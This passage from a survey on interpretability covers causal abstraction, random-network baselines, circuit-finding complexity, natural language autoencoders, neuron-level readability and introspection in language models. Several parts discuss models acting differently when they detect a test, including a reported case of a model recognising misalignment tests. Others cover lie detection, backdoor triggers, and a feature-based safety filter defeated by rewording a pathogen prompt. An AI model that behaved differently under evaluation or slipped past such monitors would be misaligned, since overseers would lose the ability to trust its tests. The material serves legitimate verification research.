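Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used the same name-completion task as Mahale and an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm perfectly matched language models of several sizes whose weights were still random. These models couldn't do the task at all, so the fifth premise seems to matter less in practice than in the proof.

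However, the maps often depended on the examples used to find them. When the researchers trained a map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. A map that had located a real step in the model's processing should also work on new names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

### Narrowing the choice

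The simplest way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps scored almost perfectly only once the model had learned the task, while the most flexible map did so from the start. This suggests that the linear maps detected something the model had learned, although the researchers say they can't give a formal reason to prefer them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks do have such variables, so a search limited to linear maps could miss real ones.

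Linear maps can also combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for, as *Parasite Features* (2026) shows. This becomes more likely with more expressive maps. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists several safeguards, such as assigning each variable a separate part of the network and intervening on several parts at once, but says they don't rule out contrived maps altogether.

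Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. This doesn't help with the network in which A and B both copy the input, because "A does it" and "B does it" are equally simple and both incomplete. Simplicity can also mean different things. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network takes inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and combines the outputs of its six parts with XOR (written $\oplus$). One part outputs $x_2$, two output $x_1$, two output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the last always outputs 0. Equal outputs cancel in pairs, so the network outputs $x_2$.

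The part that outputs $x_2$ produces the right answer by itself. So does a pair of one $x_1$ part and one $x_1 \oplus x_2$ part, because $x_1$ cancels and leaves $x_2$. Neither circuit works if any of its parts is removed. The single part is the smaller circuit, but the network doesn't just copy $x_2$, since it computes all six parts.

Researchers could also accept more than one explanation. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's and get identical predictions, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether different explanations of a network might be equivalent in the same way. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that the alignment between a network and an algorithm isn't unique, and compares circuits using simpler models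 that abstract them.

A set of explanations can be enough for verification if they all agree on the property being verified. Suppose a hundred explanations fit a chatbot's refusals, and all of them imply that it will refuse to help with a bomb in any language. Then it doesn't matter which one is right. But if half of them imply that the chatbot refuses only when it detects a test, the most important question, whether it will refuse in real use, is still open.

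### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance, and it did not correct for this.

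*The Dead Salmons* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because its methods often find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to explain. The paper cites examples from probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. Suppose an explanation gets a score $T$ on the trained network, and $k$ of $B$ randomised copies score at least as high. The p-value is then

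$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}.$$

With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01. If 30 of the copies do at least as well as the trained network, $p$ is about 0.31, and the score is no evidence that the network has learned anything relevant.

The paper applies this test to three sets of probes. The first set used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. The second set predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The third set used a small Pythia model to predict the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the last layers clearly beat those on random copies. But the representations of the names already contained much of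 the geographical information before they reached the first layer, and random layers preserved about four fifths of what probes could recover at that point.

The probes on random networks detected real information. A review that contains "dreadful" is probably negative, and a random network can preserve the difference between "dreadful" and "delightful" well enough for a probe to use it. But the probe's success doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise negative reviews. Comparison with random copies also reveals the problem with the flexible maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, since a map that scores perfectly on a random model can't do better on a trained one.

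This test takes little compute and works on large models, but it only rules out explanations that would fit almost anything. It can't show which neuron computes "or" in the two-neuron XOR network, because both readings describe that particular network and differ only about what would happen if someone changed it. *The Dead Salmons* therefore separates statistical error from non-identifiability. More data reduces statistical error, but if several explanations fit equally well, researchers need a different kind of experiment. New kinds of intervention can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

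### The cost of finding a circuit

A network with 1,000 components has $2^{1000}$ possible circuits, or about $10^{301}$, so nobody can test them all. Testing even one can be infeasible if the circuit has to match the network on every input. The 3-SAT network from the proof that verification is NP-complete shows why. It has $n$ values $t_1, \dots, t_n$, each of which is 1 if the input meets one of the puzzle's conditions. Add one more neuron at the end:

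$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(t_1 + \dots + t_n - (n-1)\big).$$

For inputs of zeros and ones, $s$ is 1 if the input solves the puzzle and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone proposes an empty circuit, which always outputs 0. It matches the network on every such input exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A method that could quickly check any circuit against all inputs could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

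Settling for a roughly minimal circuit doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose the output has to pass through a chain of 1,000 further neurons, each of which copies the one before. If the puzzle has no solution, the smallest matching circuit is empty. If it has one, any matching circuit needs the whole chain, so it has more than 1,000 neurons. A method guaranteed to find a circuit with at most 999 neurons more than necessary would still reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. So would a method guaranteed to come within a factor of ten of the smallest size, because it would have to return an empty circuit whenever the smallest one is empty.

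Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham have studied the complexity of circuit discovery, and Méloux and colleagues take the hardness results from that work as a sign that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits. These are worst-case results, so they don't establish how hard the search is in a particular trained network.

Weaker goals can be much easier to reach. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that works and contains at least one component it needs. To find one, a program puts the components in order and checks whether the network still works without the first half. The program then tries removing more components if the network works and fewer if it doesn't. With 1,000 components, about ten checks are enough to find a point where removing one more component breaks the circuit. But the other components in the circuit may all be unnecessary,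 and each check is still hard if it has to cover every input.

### Circuits with a proof

Hadad and colleagues used a verifier, α,β-CROWN, to find circuits that provably match a network throughout a region of inputs. Their program feeds the same input to the network and the circuit, and the verifier checks whether the two outputs could ever differ by more than a set tolerance. The program tries removing one component at a time, and keeps each removal only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still matches.

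They compared this with the usual approach, which checks each removal on sample inputs. Each method produced 100 circuits per task, and the next table gives average sizes and times. A circuit holds if it stays within the tolerance for every slight change to the images.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold | Certified circuits that hold | Components (sampled / certified) | Seconds (sampled / certified) |
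|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

Certified circuits need only a few more components than sampled ones, so most sampled circuits seem to be missing something small but important. Producing a certified circuit takes about 2,000 to 18,000 times as much computing time. The networks are small image classifiers, and each proof covers only inputs close to particular images.

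A second kind of proof deals with the components outside the circuit. Researchers usually set these to zero or to their average, which are both arbitrary choices. Hadad and colleagues instead required the circuit to give nearly the same output for any values of the other components that some input in the region would produce. In the network with two copying nodes, this rules out the explanation "A does it". If B can be 1 while the input is 0, the output is wrong, so only A and B together pass. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their average met this requirement.

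These proofs improve on sampling, but they establish only that a circuit's output matches the network's. Removing the components in a different order can lead to a different certified circuit. The proofs also don't establish what any component means. In the XOR network, $u$ and $v$ together form a circuit that matches perfectly, but someone still has to work out which of them computes "or".

### Features that change when the wording does

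For language models, researchers often read features from replacement networks such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. An interpretation based on these features can fail because the replacement doesn't match the model, or because the features change when they shouldn't. To illustrate the second problem, Ladner and Althoff gave a model a sentence about growing a dangerous culture in a laboratory, and the most active features concerned pathogens. After a slight rewording, the most active features concerned workplace culture. A safety system that relied on these features would have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

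Researchers tested replacement networks for five language models by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording. When a single word was replaced with a synonym, the two versions shared roughly 8 to 16 of the 20 features in the layer with the least overlap, depending on the model and the type of replacement. After a complete rewording, they shared about 2 to 11, so most of the 20 features usually changed.

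The underlying models are fragile too, so not all of this comes from the replacement networks. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, GPT-2's own prediction of the next word changed 21% of the time. Some of these changes may be right, because dictionary synonyms don't always preserve the meaning in context. If the model processes two sentences differently, a faithful replacement network should have different features for them. The overlap between features therefore doesn't measure faithfulness by itself, since a useless replacement network whose features never changed would get a perfect score.

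Ladner and Althoff measured faithfulness separately, by computing certified bounds on the replacement network's error. To tighten the bound for one layer of GPT-2, they retrained a sparse autoencoder with a method that penalises large errors anywhere in the region around each sentence. This cut the certified error by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used far fewer features at a time, averaging about 14.

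Even so, the verifier could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay among the top 20 throughout the region. More may stay there in practice. The guarantee also has to cover activations in the region that no real sentence produces. Ladner and Althoff attribute most of the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself. If they are right, better replacement networks won't make the features much more stable, and developers would have to train more stable models.

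A small certified error also doesn't mean the list of features is complete. An autoencoder can copy the activations accurately without having a separate feature for a dangerous plan, because it may represent the plan as a combination of harmless-looking features.

### Is there a fact about what a model believes?

All these difficulties also affect claims about beliefs. Suppose a delivery company uses a language model to plan its routes, and a researcher claims that the model believes a certain shop is open. The researcher might look for a feature that is active when the available information implies that the shop is open. Changing the feature should change both the model's answer to "Is the shop open?" and whether the model sends a driver there. If one feature does all this, works for shops and wordings the researcher hadn't tried, and has no equivalent in random copies of the model, the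 claim is well supported.

But there might be two features, one that controls what the model tells people about the shop and another that controls where it sends drivers. They usually match, but sometimes the model tells a customer that the shop is open and doesn't send a driver there. Researchers could know exactly how both features work and still disagree about which one is the belief. More experiments wouldn't help, because the disagreement is about what "believes" means. The same question arises about a person who sincerely says that the ice is safe but won't step onto it.

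Some philosophers think that several accounts of someone's beliefs could fit even complete evidence equally well. W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that two people could write different manuals for translating a foreign language that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one manual the correct one. Daniel Dennett held a similar view of beliefs. He thought that to have a belief is to behave in a way that people can predict by attributing the belief, and that two different sets of attributions might predict equally well. Donald Davidson compared such cases to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where different numbers represent the same temperature.

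A realist would reply that a network carries out one particular algorithm, and that its beliefs, if it has any, are part of that algorithm. *The Dead Salmons* points out that realists need identifiability too, since they can't claim to have found the true algorithm unless the evidence singles it out. Realism also doesn't settle the delivery case, because both features are real parts of the algorithm and the realist still has to decide which to call a belief.

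The question of whether a model believes $p$ therefore seems likely to have one right answer in some cases and none in others, depending on whether the things people expect of a belief occur together in that model. A verifier can often avoid the problem by asking a narrower question about behaviour, such as whether the model ever tells a customer that a shop is open while planning as if it were closed, or about mechanism, such as whether the same feature controls both its answers and its plans. These questions can have definite answers even if the question about belief doesn't.

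Lie detection is harder to rephrase in this way, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A lie detector is useful only when the features behind a model's statements disagree with those behind its actions, and its designers then have to decide which feature counts as the belief before they can test whether the detector works.

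## How much of a large model can be read today?

A researcher has to find both the feature behind a model's statements and the feature behind its actions before comparing them. Current tools find some features in a large language model and miss others. The several published figures for how much these tools cover measure different things, and none of them is the percentage of a model that people understand.

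### What replacement networks leave out

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder by replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, then running the later layers on that reconstruction. If the reconstruction keeps everything those layers need, the model predicts the next token as well as before.

Early results were poor. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available into a single layer usually made a model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit usually means replacing several layers in this way.

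A common measure made the damage look small by comparing it with the damage from removing the activations entirely. Suppose a model's loss (a score for how badly it predicts the next token) is normally 2.0, rises to 10 without the activations, and is 2.4 with the copy. By this measure, the copy recovers 95% of the loss, because it prevents 7.6 points of the 8-point rise. But a much smaller model can also have a loss of 2.4.

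In 2025, Anthropic researchers replaced every MLP in a model with transcoders whose features can affect all later layers. In an 18-layer research model, the modified version's most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back the part of each activation that the transcoders missed, so the output matches the original model's exactly. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the answer. The parts they added back appear as error nodes, which affect the answer but have no interpretation. The researchers also hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model drew on one word rather than another.

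When the team applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The prompts were short, and each graph took a person hours to understand. Even a satisfying account covers only part of what the model computed for that prompt.

Features can be useful without covering everything. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda describes what a Google DeepMind team learned from working on sparse autoencoders for most of 2024. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. But when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, they did better with probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way). This is a drawback for verification, where people usually know in advance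 which property they want to check.

### Turning activations into prose

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool whose output anyone can read. A natural language autoencoder copies activations by way of a few paragraphs of English instead of a layer of sparse units. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from three copies of the same language model:

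1. The target model stays as it was. It reads a text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one token, in a layer somewhat past the middle.
2. The verbaliser receives $h$ in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads $z$ and produces a new list of numbers, $\hat h$.

Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained,

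$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 is less precise than it may sound. It means that a typical reconstruction misses by $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 55%, of the typical distance between an activation and the average.

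A verbaliser produces nonsense until it is trained to take activations in place of words, so the researchers began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and had it guess which features a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to turn the guesses back into activations. The warm start alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

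The rest of the training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. The verbaliser wrote several descriptions of each activation, and a description scored well if the reconstructor could rebuild the activation from it, whether or not the description was true. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions at the same time.

One way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model changes as expected. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrot", and ran both versions through the reconstructor $R$. They then pushed the model's activation in the direction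 of the difference, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z), \qquad h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change the rhyme.

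The push may have made the word "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered as before. This made odd answers more common than a push in a random direction did, although the edit didn't mention any answer. The result is better evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. However, the effect was fragile and did not seem to reproduce with the public version of the model.

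Some descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could confirm by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the only obvious hint in the question, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English with the answers left in the original language, and later found such data.

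Many of the details in the descriptions are false. Another model compared the claims in the Opus 4.6 descriptions with the text the target was reading. About 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or works, and 24% of claims about finer details such as quotations. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

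Anyone can check these claims by reading the text. A claim that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested can't be checked that way, and may be more or less reliable than the others. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, explains that the company's researchers read the descriptions for their themes and look for independent evidence before relying on them.

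The method also requires a lot of compute. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the warm start. The verbaliser then generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and the result would still describe only one layer.

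### Accurate copies from false descriptions

Other researchers used Anthropic's published code in 2026 to find out how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. They trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and changed only Claude's initial guesses.

First, they ended every guess with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. Then they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses. Within 200 steps, fewer than 1% of the descriptions mentioned Carthage. Both results were encouraging because they suggested that training removes whatever the activations don't support.

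In the third experiment, Claude had to make every statement in its guesses false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares this autoencoder with one that had an ordinary warm start. A claim counts as true if it is true of the text, and partly right claims get partial credit.

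| Claude's guesses | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false claims ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though more than 99% of its claims were still false. In the ordinary autoencoder, the share of true claims fell by almost two thirds while its reconstructions improved.

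False descriptions can work because they can still carry the information the reconstructor needs. If the verbaliser writes "barley" whenever the text is about wheat, and "Portugal" whenever it is about Peru, the reconstructor can learn to undo the substitutions, so no information is lost even though every description is false. The sentence about Carthage disappeared because it was the same for every text, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

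The false guesses also contained a little truth, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to get everything wrong. That word matters a great deal for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of ordinary guesses, which describes the end of the passage, still scored 0.67.

These experiments used one small, dated model and a fifth of the training text that Anthropic had used for it. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 gave far more truthful descriptions but reconstructed activations less accurately, with a score of 0.61. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation in some form the reconstructor can use, but not that the description is true when read as English. Researchers therefore need evidence other than the score to identify the right description, as they had when they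 found the mistranslated training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one form of this problem, a private code between verbaliser and reconstructor. They reordered the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French, and the scores dropped only a little. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. But it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a false claim would survive these changes as well as a true one.

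### Putting questions to an activation

A verbaliser's description of an activation may not answer a particular question about it. To get an answer, researchers can train an activation oracle, a model that takes an activation and a question and gives an answer. Training requires questions with known answers. For example, researchers tell the target model to bring up quantum mechanics, record an activation later in the conversation, and ask the oracle what the model is going to talk about.

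Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalisers into oracles with some further training of this kind. Simply rewording the question raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about ten points. Some of their errors were also harder to spot than a verbaliser's. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names. The question can also hint at the answer. An oracle asked whether the model classifies the user as a Russian speaker can make a sensible guess without using the activation, whereas a verbaliser that mentions Russian unprompted has had no such hint.

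Oracles and verbalisers are themselves large language models, so they can add inferences to what the activation contains. A probe has much less room to add information because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations. Activations may also contain information that no verbaliser can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention backdoors, where a model may be unable to state the trigger even though mechanistic methods can detect it.

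### Can researchers read the neurons directly?

All these tools are based on the assumption that a model's own neurons are too muddled to study. Evidence from 2023 gave good reason to think so. Anthropic researchers scored how well a person could interpret the neurons of a small language model, and the median score was 0 out of 14. In an OpenAI project, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure used.

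*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the evidence. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The best-known muddled neuron was in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape found in both.

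Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as all cars rather than one type of car. The superposition hypothesis implies that a network short of neurons would instead pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

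Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as growth from one concept into neighbouring ones. A neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

To follow the numbers for language models, it helps to know that their neurons are now usually a little more complicated than the ones described so far. A neuron reads the residual stream $x$ with two sets of weights, $g$ and $u$, and adds a multiple $a$ of a fixed list of numbers $w$ back to the stream:

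$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad x \;\to\; x + a\,w.$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is open or nearly shut. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can either add $w$ or subtract it, and its reasons for each may differ. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's poles.

In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the exact share depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or several.

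Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic evidence for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its groups of neurons (experts) for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than any other.

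AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model used these descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random passages, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because for a neuron that responds to Colorado, even a description as vague as "American places" would rule out most random passages. A harder test switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. The predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired, so the descriptions miss something even about strong activations.

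Two other teams reached compatible results with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control one grammatical behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

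One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why a neuron's effect on the output matters. It is active in texts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the Bible. In both, it makes the word "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper and John is the traditional author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based only on when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

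Shone and Dunlap read these outputs with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in the residual stream would affect the model's later output, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions distorts this average, and they have built a version of the lens that reduces the distortion. The 1% figure may therefore change as the lens improves.

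### From single neurons to the whole model

If these results hold up, researchers don't need replacement networks for much of their work. A layer's MLP output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add, so a circuit made of neurons needs no error nodes for the MLPs. Researchers also don't need to train an autoencoder or check whether it learned the right features. They would still have to explain attention, and the description of a neuron would still be an interpretation to which there could be alternatives.

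Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also used the neurons as they are to steer models, which worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had similarly done worse than probes at Google DeepMind.

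A sparse model can still have many active neurons to explain. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in each layer. In a model with 40 such layers, that leaves 12,800 active neurons per token, or 12.8 million activations in an answer of 1,000 tokens. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need if the loss may rise by at most 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons for each token than the smallest did (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons.

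The few neurons that nobody understands also matter more for verification than their share suggests. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron. If 2% to 4% of the poles are not understood, that leaves between 65,000 and 130,000. Since about 100 neurons can control a behaviour, this group could easily include enough to produce one that a verifier would want to rule out. Even poles with known functions could produce such a behaviour in combination.

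This helps explain why experts disagree so widely. *Media Monitor* also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90% if one is about how the whole model works and the other is about what single neurons do. Chris Potts of Stanford University was more dismissive, saying that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. That was a fair description of the evidence in October, but in November Tigges's and Shone's teams published measurements that considerably strengthen the evidence for the claim about single neurons.

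### What should interpretability aim for?

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He compared this to a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power before its release.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued the following month that the search for mechanisms was misguided. They compared AI models to other complex systems, such as weather and brains, which people seldom understand by tracing every small part. They thought it might be impossible to compress a model that takes up terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended studying a model's high-level representations instead.

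Their argument is strongest against the hope that one person could understand a complete explanation. It has less force if the explanation can be as long as necessary and AI agents do the reading, as in the work on Qwen3.6. But people then have to rely on descriptions they can only spot-check, and the agents' descriptions of neurons were good but not perfect.

Neel Nanda also argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, but could be one safeguard among several. By the end of the year, Nanda's team had accordingly moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that it could help solve directly and measure progress on, as Smith, Nanda and six others describe in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of the cases that persuaded Nanda came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly in tests of misalignment, partly because it recognised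 them as tests. To make the model less aware of the test, researchers calculated the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations. Nanda points out that years of work on complete explanations had contributed nothing to this method.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't put into words, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The change is compatible with Amodei's goal, because a tool can detect most problems without explaining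 the whole model. But the team has given up, at least for now, on the kind of understanding that could show that a model has no undetected problems.

The survey by Barez and colleagues treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research programmes, each with its own aims and assumptions. On coverage, the work on neurons supports the survey's view that incomplete explanations and poor scaling are not fundamental barriers. Published estimates of the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 2% to about 90% in three years, and no theorem ruled out this increase, although the models and the scoring also changed.

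In the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, longer training improved the copies but made the descriptions less truthful. This suggests that more coverage won't solve the problem, and that using more computing power to improve the same score could make it worse. Researchers would need a score that rewards true descriptions, but for claims about a model's plans or suspicions, they have no independent record of the truth to base one on. They can plant a known plan in a model and test whether a tool finds it, but the tool may do worse on plans that nobody planted.

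## Can a model reliably report on its own workings?

A verifier who asks a language model how it works, instead of decoding its activations, may get a plausible but false account, because the model has learned from many human descriptions of thinking. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

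A model that gives a false report about its own states might still have access to them in other cases. Researchers have studied when self-reports depend on the states they describe, and they disagree partly because they define introspection differently.

### What counts as introspection?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Their example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A model wrote a sentence about elephants, then judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. High temperatures tend to produce odder sentences, so the setting could cause a correct report.

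Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too loose. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access: the process must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without the limit on computation, no model would qualify, because an outsider with the weights and unlimited computing power could reproduce every activation.

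Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also require the report to come from a second-order representation, meaning one that represents something about the model's other representations. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might detect tampering reliably, but it would fail this requirement, just as a smoke alarm detects fires without representing anything about them.

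A verifier could still use such an alarm. The stricter definition matters when someone wants to use the reports they have tested as grounds for trusting reports they can't test. A model with a general ability to represent its own states might report accurately on a new kind of state, but an alarm detects only the states that happen to trigger it.

Song and colleagues repeated the temperature task with four models from OpenAI and Google, at settings from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its prompt and sentence, and neither was better than guessing.

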